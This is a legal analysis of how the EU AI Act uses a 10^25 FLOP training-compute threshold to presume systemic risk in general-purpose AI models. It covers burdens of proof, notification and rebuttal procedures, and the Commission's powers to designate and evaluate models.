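# Rebuttable presumptions and the burden of proof when training compute triggers AI model regulation

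## Training compute, presumptions and burdens of proof

Some laws on artificial intelligence use the amount of computation spent on training a model to determine whether they regulate it. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and imposes extra duties on providers of those "with systemic risk". Systemic risk is, roughly, risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the Union market and can spread at scale. The provider (whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market) has extra duties that include testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

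A model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. These are hard to establish directly, so under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes them in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider may then try to show that its model is an exception. Most of the argument about such rules concerns who has to prove what once a model exceeds the threshold, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

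### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips to reach 10^25 operations in a week, and more in practice, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

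For language models there is a quick way to estimate the total. During training the model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward (one multiplication and one addition), when the model makes a prediction. It costs about four more on the way back, when the computer works out how to change each parameter. With P parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore

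C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this approximation for large "dense" language models, the kind that use all their parameters on every token. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below the EU threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, which is above it. The model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

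A provider can also estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With either method, the Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. That margin is wide enough that a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 could fall on either side of the threshold, since the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The same is true of the 17-trillion-token model.

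Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on which computation counts. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act (recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law) makes the count cumulative, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. The Commission excludes computation spent on testing the model, on failed experiments, and on training a parent model whose outputs the new one learns from. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning usually uses around 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Fine-tuning can still matter near the threshold, since adding 14% to the compute for the 15-trillion-token model brings it to 1.03 × 10^25.

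### Why legislators chose compute

Compute can be estimated before training starts, because a developer has to reserve chips and money for a large run in advance. The Commission accordingly expects providers to estimate their total by then. Measuring capabilities is the obvious alternative, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and a regulator may want precautions in place during training. The Commission also likes that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which most providers can work out fairly easily.

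Large amounts of compute are also expensive, which keeps small firms and university groups outside the rule. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost at about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run. These figures assume what they call an optimistic rental price and exclude staff and earlier experiments. They add that the measure is hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold without changing its methods will generally end up with a weaker model. A cloud company can also check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

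Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to go with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but each of these correlations is loose. The recital describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and because the approximation is imperfect, there is room for a provider to rebut the presumption.

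### What a presumption does

A presumption is a rule that treats one fact as established once someone has shown another. The AI Act does not define the term, but American evidence codes do, and their definitions are useful even though they are not binding in the EU. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 301 Definitions* describe a presumption as a rebuttable assumption of fact that the law requires from another fact. It differs from an inference, which a judge or jury may choose whether to draw, because the law requires it.

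In the textbook example of a presumption, someone who shows that they correctly addressed and posted a letter does not have to show that it arrived, because the law presumes that it did. One real case began in July 2019, when the Hawaiian Homes Commission, a state agency, cancelled Leland Olepau's lease and certified that it had posted the order to him. The time for an appeal ran out at the end of August. Olepau appealed the following February, saying that he had first seen the order in January, when an official handed it to him in an envelope with one wrong address crossed out and another written in. The trial court dismissed the appeal as late.

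In *Rosquita v. Hawaiian Homes Commission*, Judge Hiraoka (2023), writing for Hawaii's Intermediate Court of Appeals, sent the case back. The presumption of delivery had applied, but Olepau's detailed account and the copy of the envelope were enough to rebut it. The presumption then dropped out, but Olepau had not won, because the trial court still had to hold a hearing and decide from the evidence whether the letter had arrived.

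Under an irrebuttable (or "conclusive") presumption, proof that the letter was mailed would have settled the matter. Hiraoka held that the agency could not have such a presumption here, because the letter took away a property right and due process required a chance to answer. But legislatures generally can and do write conclusive presumptions, which, according to the commentary to Hawaii's rule, "resemble substantive legal rules". If the AI Act conclusively presumed that every model over 10^25 FLOP had high-impact capabilities, it would simply be regulating models over 10^25 FLOP. The reference to capabilities would explain why the legislators drew the line, but it would no longer decide any case.

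### The two burdens

"Burden of proof" covers two different things that are often confused. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward enough evidence for a point to be considered at all. Olepau met this burden with his statement and his envelope. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the point is still undecided after all the evidence is in. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. In most American civil cases the standard is a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. "Clear and convincing" proof is a more demanding standard.

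Presumptions differ in which burden they move. The presumption about letters moves only the burden of production, and Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence makes that the normal effect in federal civil cases. Other presumptions also move the burden of persuasion. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 304 Presumptions imposing burden of proof* presumes that a person who has been missing and unheard from for five years is dead, if a diligent search has turned up no satisfactory explanation. Anyone who says otherwise must persuade the court that the person is probably alive. Hawaii moves the burden of persuasion only for presumptions that serve some public policy beyond the convenience of the trial.

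By that test, a presumption meant to protect the public from systemic risk looks like the heavier kind. The EU texts are less clear. The Commission's guidelines refer to the provider's "burden of adducing evidence", which suggests a burden of production. But under *Article 52*, the Commission rejects the arguments of a provider that "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which suggests a burden of persuasion.

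The burden of persuasion matters less than people tend to assume, because it changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The US Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Schaffer v. Weast* arose from a dispute between two parents and a Maryland school district over whether the district's plan for their disabled son was good enough. An administrative judge first put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal district court then told the judge to put the burden on the school district instead. According to Quimbee's *Schaffer v. Weast*, a summary for law students, the judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. If the plan had been plainly good or plainly bad, moving the burden would not have changed the result.

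Who has the burden of proof matters much more when the standard of proof is high. Let p be the probability, after all the evidence, that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, and let s be the standard of proof. If the provider has the burden, it escapes classification only when p is greater than s. If the regulator has the burden, it must show that 1 − p is greater than s, so the provider escapes unless p is below 1 − s. The two rules give different answers only when p lies between 1 − s and s. On a more-likely-than-not standard, s is 0.5, so the rules differ only when p is exactly 0.5. If "clear and convincing" means 75%, for illustration, they differ when p is between 25% and 75%, a range that might include a great many models.

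Evidence is rarely exactly balanced, but it is often missing, and a party that has the burden of proof and offers no evidence loses under any standard. Compute rules differ from ordinary litigation in this respect because legislators chose compute as a measure that providers know early, when there is the least evidence about capabilities. A provider about to train the 17-trillion-token model can offer forecasts and the record of its previous models, but no test results. Whoever has the burden of persuasion at that point could well lose because of it.

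The American default does not settle who should bear the burden of proof. In *Schaffer* the Supreme Court placed the burden where it usually lies, on the party seeking relief, but JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling [US SC]* (2005) reports that the Court immediately added that the rule has exceptions. In a dispute over a model, the party seeking relief could equally be seen as the regulator, which wants to impose duties, or the provider, which wants an exemption from duties that otherwise apply.

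### Three designs

A legislature that wants to use compute has three main ways to do it.

A training compute threshold can put the burden of proof on the developer. A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to belong in the regulated class unless the developer shows that it does not. The AI Act applies this rule to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A law can require the regulator to prove that a model belongs in the regulated class. Training compute may then prompt an inquiry or serve as one piece of evidence, but the model stays outside the class until the regulator has met that burden. The EU AI Act also includes a version of this approach, since the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, whatever its training compute.

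A rule can instead apply duties to all models above a fixed training-compute threshold and to none below it, regardless of their capabilities. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used such a threshold, 10^26 operations, for its reporting duties until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The two models from the worked example fare differently under each, assuming a line at 10^25 FLOP and no useful evidence about what either can do:

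| Design | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP | What the parties can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must rebut | Outside the class | Inside | Compute and capabilities |
| Regulator must prove | Outside | Outside | Capabilities |
| Fixed line | Outside | Inside | Compute only |

The first design and the fixed line produce different results only when a developer presents persuasive evidence, so the value of a right of rebuttal depends on whether developers can provide such evidence.

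### Classifying a model and restricting it

All of this concerns classification, the decision that a model belongs in the regulated class. Whether a regulator may then order changes to the model or take it off the market is a separate question, and the burden of proof need not fall on the same party. A provider wrongly placed in the class pays for evaluations and security it did not need but can keep selling its model, whereas a provider wrongly told to withdraw its model loses the product. Someone could therefore consistently want the provider to carry the burden for classification and the regulator to carry it for orders to change or withdraw a model.

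Heim and Koessler similarly propose using compute as an "initial filter" to bring a model to the regulator's attention, then using evaluations and risk assessments to determine which safeguards it ultimately needs. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose determining safeguards with capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability that trigger further safety measures.

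The AI Act separates the stages less cleanly. Classification by itself obliges a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so some of the burden of making a model safer begins at that point. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may later request specific mitigation measures if its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Crossing a compute threshold would not meet that condition. The Commission may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article does not repeat the evidential test for these requests and requires only that they be "necessary and appropriate", so the strength of evidence needed is least defined for the measures that could harm the provider most.

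## How the EU presumption, notification and rebuttal work

Article 51 of the AI Act defines the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk and contains the presumption. Article 52 covers how a provider notifies the European Commission and how it can contest the classification. Neither article goes into much detail, so most of the working procedure comes from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

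Providers had little time to absorb the procedure. According to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the preliminary guidelines covered systemic-risk models only where one company modifies another's model. The rules on contesting a classification appeared in the final text of 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties began to apply. Neither the relevant articles of the Act nor the guidelines have changed since. The European Commission's consolidated text of the Act from July 2026 marks no amendments to either article, and its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers the July 2025 text and lists no revision.

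### From compute to classification

A model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities (Article 51(1)(a)) or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (Article 51(1)(b)). The presumption in Article 51(2) applies to the first condition. The provider owes the extra duties from the moment its model meets that condition, without any decision by the Commission or action by the provider.

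These rules apply only to general-purpose models, so providers of other models have no presumption to rebut. The Commission's rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that an earlier working paper had suggested 10^22. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is outside the rules regardless of its training compute.

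Article 51(1)(a) provides for regulators to evaluate capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can specify these, and adjust the compute threshold, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Without such an act, under the guidelines a provider must notify only when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or when a company substantially modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

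A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best in the world would meet the capability condition, so its provider would have the extra duties. But under the guidelines' interpretation, the provider would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission would have to find out for itself and designate the model.

### The estimate and the two-week deadline

Take an invented provider that plans a dense language model with 200 billion parameters and 19.2 trillion tokens of training text. The usual approximation gives

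6 × (200 × 10^9) × (19.2 × 10^12) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission expects the provider to make this estimate before the large pre-training run, the main run in which a model acquires its general abilities. An error of up to 30% either way would put the true total between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25, so the model would still be over the threshold.

Suppose the provider settles its plan and makes the estimate on 1 February 2027. Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The deadline is therefore 15 February, before training has started.

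The notification can be brief, but it must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, here 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at the number, including any approximations. If the provider wants to argue that its model should not be in the class, it submits those arguments with the notification.

According to the preamble text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 112*, the deadline comes early to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, time to prepare. The recital describes early notice as especially important for open-source models, because compliance measures may be harder to put in place after release.

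If training begins on 1 March and runs at a steady rate for 100 days, the model passes 10^25 FLOP about 43% of the way through, on 13 April. In the Commission's view, the extra duties apply from that point. But under the guidelines, risk assessment should continue throughout the model's lifecycle, which begins at the start of the large pre-training run, so a careful provider would begin assessing risk on 1 March.

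A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold does not have to notify, but it must keep tracking its compute during and after training. The Commission treats any later changes a provider makes to its own model as part of the same model, so compute-heavy fine-tuning can take a model over the threshold after release. A provider that fails to notify when required may face a fine, and the Commission can designate the model anyway.

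### Building on another company's model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers. Without this rule, a literal reading of the cumulative count could cover anyone who fine-tuned the hypothetical model, because the original 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would count towards the new version's total.

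For the invented model, a third is about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used 10^23 FLOP to adapt it for legal work would be far below that. If the original had high-impact capabilities, a company that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have to notify the Commission, because the guidelines presume that the modified version has them too. That company could present arguments against the presumption, like any other provider.

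The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for modifiers who don't know how much compute training the original model took. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the modifier uses a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The one-third rule keeps most companies that adapt large models out of the class. It comes from guidelines that a court does not have to follow, not from Article 51 or 52.

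### What the provider has to rebut

The Act and the guidelines differ on what a provider may argue. Article 52(2) lets a provider show that "exceptionally, although it meets that requirement", its model presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The requirement, set out in Article 51(1)(a), is that the model has high-impact capabilities. On a literal reading, the provider concedes that its model is among the most capable but argues that it still poses no systemic risk. The article does not mention the argument that most providers would want to make, that the model is not that capable.

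According to the guidelines, a provider that shows its model lacks high-impact capabilities has also shown that the model presents no systemic risk, because the Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to" those capabilities.

Law firms summarise the grounds for rebuttal differently. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* lists both the argument that a model is not highly capable and the argument, from Article 52(2), that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk. Freshfields mentions only the first, which Article 52(2) does not spell out.

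The Commission's reading is probably right. Article 51(2) uses the word "presumed", and a presumption that no provider could contest would be little more than a fixed threshold. Recital 111 also supports this reading because it treats compute as only an approximation. Under Recital 112, the provider demonstrates an absence of systemic risk after its model "meets the applicable threshold", a phrase that could refer to compute as easily as to capability.

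A court might still hold providers to the literal wording. A provider with a large but mediocre model would then have to argue about the model's reach and its effects on health, safety or fundamental rights, rather than make the point more directly by comparing test scores. It might well succeed, since a mediocre model is unlikely to pose risks specific to the most advanced ones, but its evidence would probably be more speculative.

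It is hard for a provider to argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, because the European Commission has ruled out the most obvious argument, which is that the provider has installed safeguards or plans to. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can count the safeguards towards its duty to mitigate those risks.

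This rule makes sense because a provider that could leave the class by promising filters and access controls would then have no legal duty to maintain the safeguards that justified its exit. The Commission can attach conditions to an exemption, since the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. But the Commission would depend on the provider to report that its safeguards had weakened, whereas a model in the class needs continuous risk assessment.

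That leaves the model's "specific characteristics", but the guidelines give no example of one that would be enough. The definition of systemic risk depends on a model's reach and on harmful effects that can spread at scale, so a provider might point out that it supplies its model to only a few hospitals. It is unclear whether this limited supply is a characteristic or a mitigation. Similarly, a model may lack a dangerous capability if the provider removes virology from its training data, but if the provider keeps the virology and makes the model refuse to discuss it, the refusal looks like a safeguard.

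### The evidence and the test

A provider that makes the capability argument should include what it knows at the time about the model's "achieved or anticipated capabilities". Before training, the provider can only offer forecasts. The guidelines mention scaling analyses, in which a developer measures how smaller models' scores rise with compute and extrapolates to the full training run. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that could affect capability, such as the model's architecture, training data and methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can handle at once.

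The hypothetical provider might report that its smaller models perform worse than competitors' models of similar size, and that, based on this trend, it expects the finished model to score well below the current leaders on standard benchmarks. Determining how far such evidence can show that a model lacks a capability is technically difficult.

The Commission will consider the training compute again, including how far it exceeds the threshold. The invented provider, at 2.3 times the threshold, starts in a worse position than one at 1.1 times. Compute counts twice, first to raise the presumption and then as evidence that the presumption is correct. This is reasonable to the extent that compute predicts capability, since a larger excess is then stronger evidence. But the size of the training run also counts against a provider whose whole case is that its model used a great deal of compute inefficiently.

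The timing of the comparison is also a problem, because the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". The invented provider notifies in February and plans to release its model in September, when the leading models will probably have improved. If the Commission compares the model's forecast performance with that of the leading models in February, the model may look advanced even if it will be ordinary on release.

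The provider has to present this evidence. The Commission then assesses whether the provider has made sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. This test comes from EU digital markets law and does not appear in Article 52.

The provider only has to call the presumption into question, which is easier than disproving it. However, it must do so "manifestly", which suggests that the doubt has to be plain without a long investigation. A provider should meet this test if its model obviously fails at tasks that the leading models do easily, but it might not if it relies on an intricate statistical argument, even one that is probably right.

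Article 52(3) seems stricter than the guidelines, because under it the provider is expected to demonstrate an absence of risk, not just manifest doubt about capabilities. But it requires the Commission to reject arguments that are poorly substantiated "and" fail to demonstrate that absence, so it does not clearly cover a provider whose arguments are well substantiated but fall short of proof. That provider could win under the guidelines but would lose if Article 52(3) places the burden of persuasion on providers.

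In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper calls the criteria "qualitative and discretionary" and thinks they give the Commission broad leeway. That seems fair, since the guidelines do not name a benchmark, a score or a required distance from the leading models.

### While the Commission decides

Presenting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. The invented provider must therefore carry out all the extra duties from 13 April, whatever it wrote in February. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary by a non-profit that works on AI risk, interprets the guidelines the same way.

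Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The provider's duties continue until the Commission decides, so any delay disadvantages the provider. If the Commission never answered, the model would stay in the class indefinitely. The lack of a deadline therefore has much the same effect as putting the burden of persuasion on the provider, since in both cases an unresolved question leaves the model in the class.

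Under the guidelines, the provider is entitled to a draft of the decision before a rejection, a chance to respond and access to its file, subject to confidentiality. The guidelines cite Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights for these protections. The Commission must also give reasons for its final decision.

These rights matter more than usual here because Article 52(2) has the provider submit its arguments with the notification. A provider that had only forecasts in February may have real test results by the time it receives the draft, and its response is the natural place to present them. The guidelines do not commit the Commission to considering new results, but refusing to do so would be hard to reconcile with the right to be heard.

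Providers have more definite rights in other proceedings under the Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs the Commission's evaluations of models and proceedings that may lead to fines. It gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and has eleven paragraphs on access to the file. None of this applies to rebuttals. A provider contesting its classification has at most two weeks to prepare its initial case after learning that its model will cross the threshold. Its rights then depend on general principles of EU law and the Commission's rules of procedure.

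### Acceptance, rejection and the courts

Suppose the invented provider releases its model in September 2027 and the Commission decides on 1 October.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class and the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. Acceptance has no retroactive effect, so the provider will have been subject to those duties for more than five months.

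The exemption is also conditional. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete or misleading information. A new round of training that made the model much better at programming could well count as a substantial change. The Commission can then reverse its acceptance. Separately, it can still designate the model on its own initiative.

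If the Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms that the model has been in the class since 13 April. A provider that neglected its duties while waiting for the decision could face a fine for that period. According to the text of the implementing regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, not counting any time the EU courts spend reviewing its decision.

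The provider can challenge a rejection in the General Court of the European Union, generally within two months of learning of the decision, under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The court would check whether the Commission had its facts right, followed the proper procedure, gave adequate reasons and interpreted the law correctly. On complex technical judgments, such as how a forecast compares with the leading models, EU courts usually intervene only if they find a manifest error. The provider would face this test after already having had to raise manifest doubt before the Commission.

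The provider has a better chance on questions of law, because the guidelines do not bind the court. It could argue, for example, that nothing in Article 52(2) allows the Commission to disregard mitigations. Bringing a case does not suspend the rejection, so the provider would need a separate court order to suspend its duties in the meantime. If the provider won, the Commission would have to reconsider the arguments in light of the judgment, and could reject them again for legally sound reasons. The losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

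If the Commission never decides, there is no decision to annul, because the classification follows directly from the Act. The provider could then use Article 265 of the same treaty to formally call on the Commission to act and, if the Commission took no position within two months, sue it for failing to act. Winning would get the provider a decision, but not necessarily an exemption.

### A model that falls behind

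High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, and the guidelines say the required level will rise over time. The invented model might match the leading models in 2027 and be well behind them by 2029. The presumption will still apply, because the model's training compute will be at least 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Article 52 gives the model's provider no procedure for arguing that circumstances have changed. The provider had to present its arguments with the notification, which it did in 2027. Article 52(5) lets a provider request reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated the model under Article 52(4). The providers of two equally outdated models can therefore have different rights, depending on whether the model entered the class by the Commission's own decision or through the presumption.

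The omission looks more like an oversight than a considered policy. The provider of a presumed model already had a chance to argue its case, which might be a reason for the difference, but that chance concerned the model's position at the time of notification, and reassessment is for reasons that arise later.

The provider could argue that its model left the class automatically. Article 51(1)(a) covers a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep its published list of systemic-risk models up to date, which suggests that models can come off it. This is a decent argument, but a provider that relied on it and stopped complying would risk the Commission or the courts disagreeing. Asking the Commission informally to reconsider would be safer, although Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to reply.

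The Commission could also raise the threshold. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review". According to a report on an internal note, summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the review was one of the Commission's priorities for the year, but it had set aside work on systemic-risk criteria. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. Raising it to 10^26 would remove the presumption for the invented model, but also for every other model between the two figures, including any that were still among the most advanced.

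The gap may burden providers less than it first appears. The guidelines require risk measures to be proportionate to the systemic risks, so a provider should be able to do less for a model that many others have overtaken. It can also withdraw an old model from sale. Neither point helps much when long contracts require the provider to keep the model available, and the model stays in the class even if its provider's duties are lighter.

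### The record so far

No public record of a rebuttal filed or decided under Article 52 had been found by early December 2026, so it is not known how the Commission applies the "manifestly" test in practice.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that they became enforceable only on 2 August 2026. Before then, the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies about compliance, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions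 about their duties. The AI Office therefore treats some models as posing systemic risk, but it is unclear from the requests whether any provider had contested that classification.

Rebuttals could also have happened without the public knowing, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish notifications, arguments or its decisions on them. The list of systemic-risk models under Article 52(6) would not help much in identifying rebuttals, since an exempted model would not appear on it.

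Some providers may also have decided that a rebuttal was not worth pursuing. They would have to comply while they waited for a decision, and they could win on capability only by telling the regulator that their new model was not among the best. A company that already follows the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's requirements, might save little by leaving the class. Providers of older models that have fallen behind are perhaps the most likely to seek a rebuttal, but those that put models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so they have had less reason to seek one so far.

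## How the Commission can designate a model itself

The notification procedure depends on providers reporting their own models, and the presumption covers only models above the compute threshold. The AI Act therefore also lets the European Commission put a model in the systemic-risk class by its own decision, called designation. The Commission can designate a model that the provider should have notified, or one that it judges equivalent to the most advanced models, whatever the training compute.

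### Missed notifications and equivalent models

Suppose a provider trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and does not notify the Commission. Article 52(1), in the European Commission's text, allows the Commission to designate a model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified". The Commission would need evidence of the training compute, but could then rely on the presumption for the model's capabilities. The designation would mostly confirm a status the model already had, so the provider could face a fine for the period before the decision.

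The Commission cannot rely on the presumption for a model below the compute threshold. Under Article 51(1)(b) of the Act, it may still decide that the model has equivalent "capabilities or an impact", but it must base that decision on the criteria in Annex XIII. The extra duties cannot begin before the decision, because the model enters the class only through it. Under Article 297 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a decision addressed to a company takes effect when the company receives notice of it. Article 52 provides no transition period, even though the model may have been on sale for months.

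| | Missed notification | Equivalent model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 52(1) | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) |
| What the Commission must establish | Compute above 10^25 FLOP, or high-impact capabilities directly | Equivalent capabilities or impact, using Annex XIII |
| When the extra duties begin | When the model met the capability condition | When the decision takes effect |
| Right to request reassessment | No | Yes, after six months |

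Some models fit both grounds for designation. If a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP matches the best in the world, the Commission could treat it as one it should have been notified about, or designate it as equivalent. The second option would be fairer to the provider, which has no duty to notify under the guidelines. It would also give the provider a right to ask for reassessment.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

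Annex XIII lists seven criteria for deciding whether a model is equivalent:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens;
- the training compute, in FLOP or estimated from the cost, time or energy that training took;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type;
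- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- whether it has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria. The Act does not weight them or specify how many a model must meet. The Commission can also change the list through delegated acts.

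A hypothetical model might have few parameters and be trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, mostly on text that a stronger model wrote. It would be well under the compute threshold, partly because the guidelines do not count the compute that went into the stronger model. But it might program almost as well as the leading models and be able to work for hours without supervision. The European Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designation, so the Commission could build a case on test results despite the model's small size.

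Under the market impact criterion, the law presumes a high impact if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The compute presumption is enough to put a model in the class, but showing that the invented model has 15,000 business users would establish only one of the seven criteria.

"Made available" may also be broader than "used". If a cloud platform with 10,000 European business customers offers the model, the presumption might apply even if only a few hundred of them have tried it. Annex XIII has no procedure for rebutting the presumption, though a provider could raise the point when the Commission hears from the provider before deciding. The criterion on end-users has no threshold.

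### What the Commission has to show

The Commission has the burden of proof when it designates a model as equivalent. It must gather the evidence, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays outside the class. Delay helps the provider here, whereas a provider contesting the compute presumption must comply while it waits. Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may" designate a model but does not have to.

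The Act does not set a standard of proof. The provider has the same rights to a hearing, to reasons and to a court challenge as a provider whose rebuttal the Commission rejects. Judges would probably also defer to the Commission on technical questions to the same degree, so the Commission's case would need to be careful and reasonable but not overwhelming.

This deference makes the burden of proof less important in court than the legal text suggests. Whether a provider challenges a designation or the rejection of its rebuttal, it has to show that the Commission made a serious mistake. The burden matters more at the beginning, when the Commission has to find out that the model exists, learn what it can do and decide whether the case is worth the effort.

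### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must include the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and the provider's point of contact.

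The preamble to the regulation that set up the panel calls for a decision by at least a simple majority of the panel's 60 members, so at least 31 would have to agree (text reproduced in Springlex, 2025, an unofficial legal database).

An alert requires only suspicion, but it does not classify a model or shift the burden of proof. Its main value is that the Commission can then use its powers to demand information and evaluate models "for the purpose of assessing the matter", after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states.

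The Act's cross-references are slightly off. Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model after an alert about a concrete risk, but does not mention alerts that a model meets the conditions for the class, which seem more relevant. The error is probably harmless, because Article 51(1)(b) refers to qualified alerts without this restriction and the Commission can always designate a model on its own initiative.

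### Demanding information and testing the model

Under *Article 91*, the Commission may demand the documents the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office or independent experts may evaluate a model to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks.

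These purposes do not fit a first designation well. A provider whose model is outside the class has not broken the extra duties, so it could object that the Commission is collecting evidence for a classification rather than checking compliance. An alert would largely answer that objection. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own tasks. According to the Commission, those tasks include advising on classification.

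If an evaluation goes ahead, the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 allows it to demand access to everything the provider's own employees can reach, such as the model's weights (its learned parameters), its source code and the computers that host it. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did.

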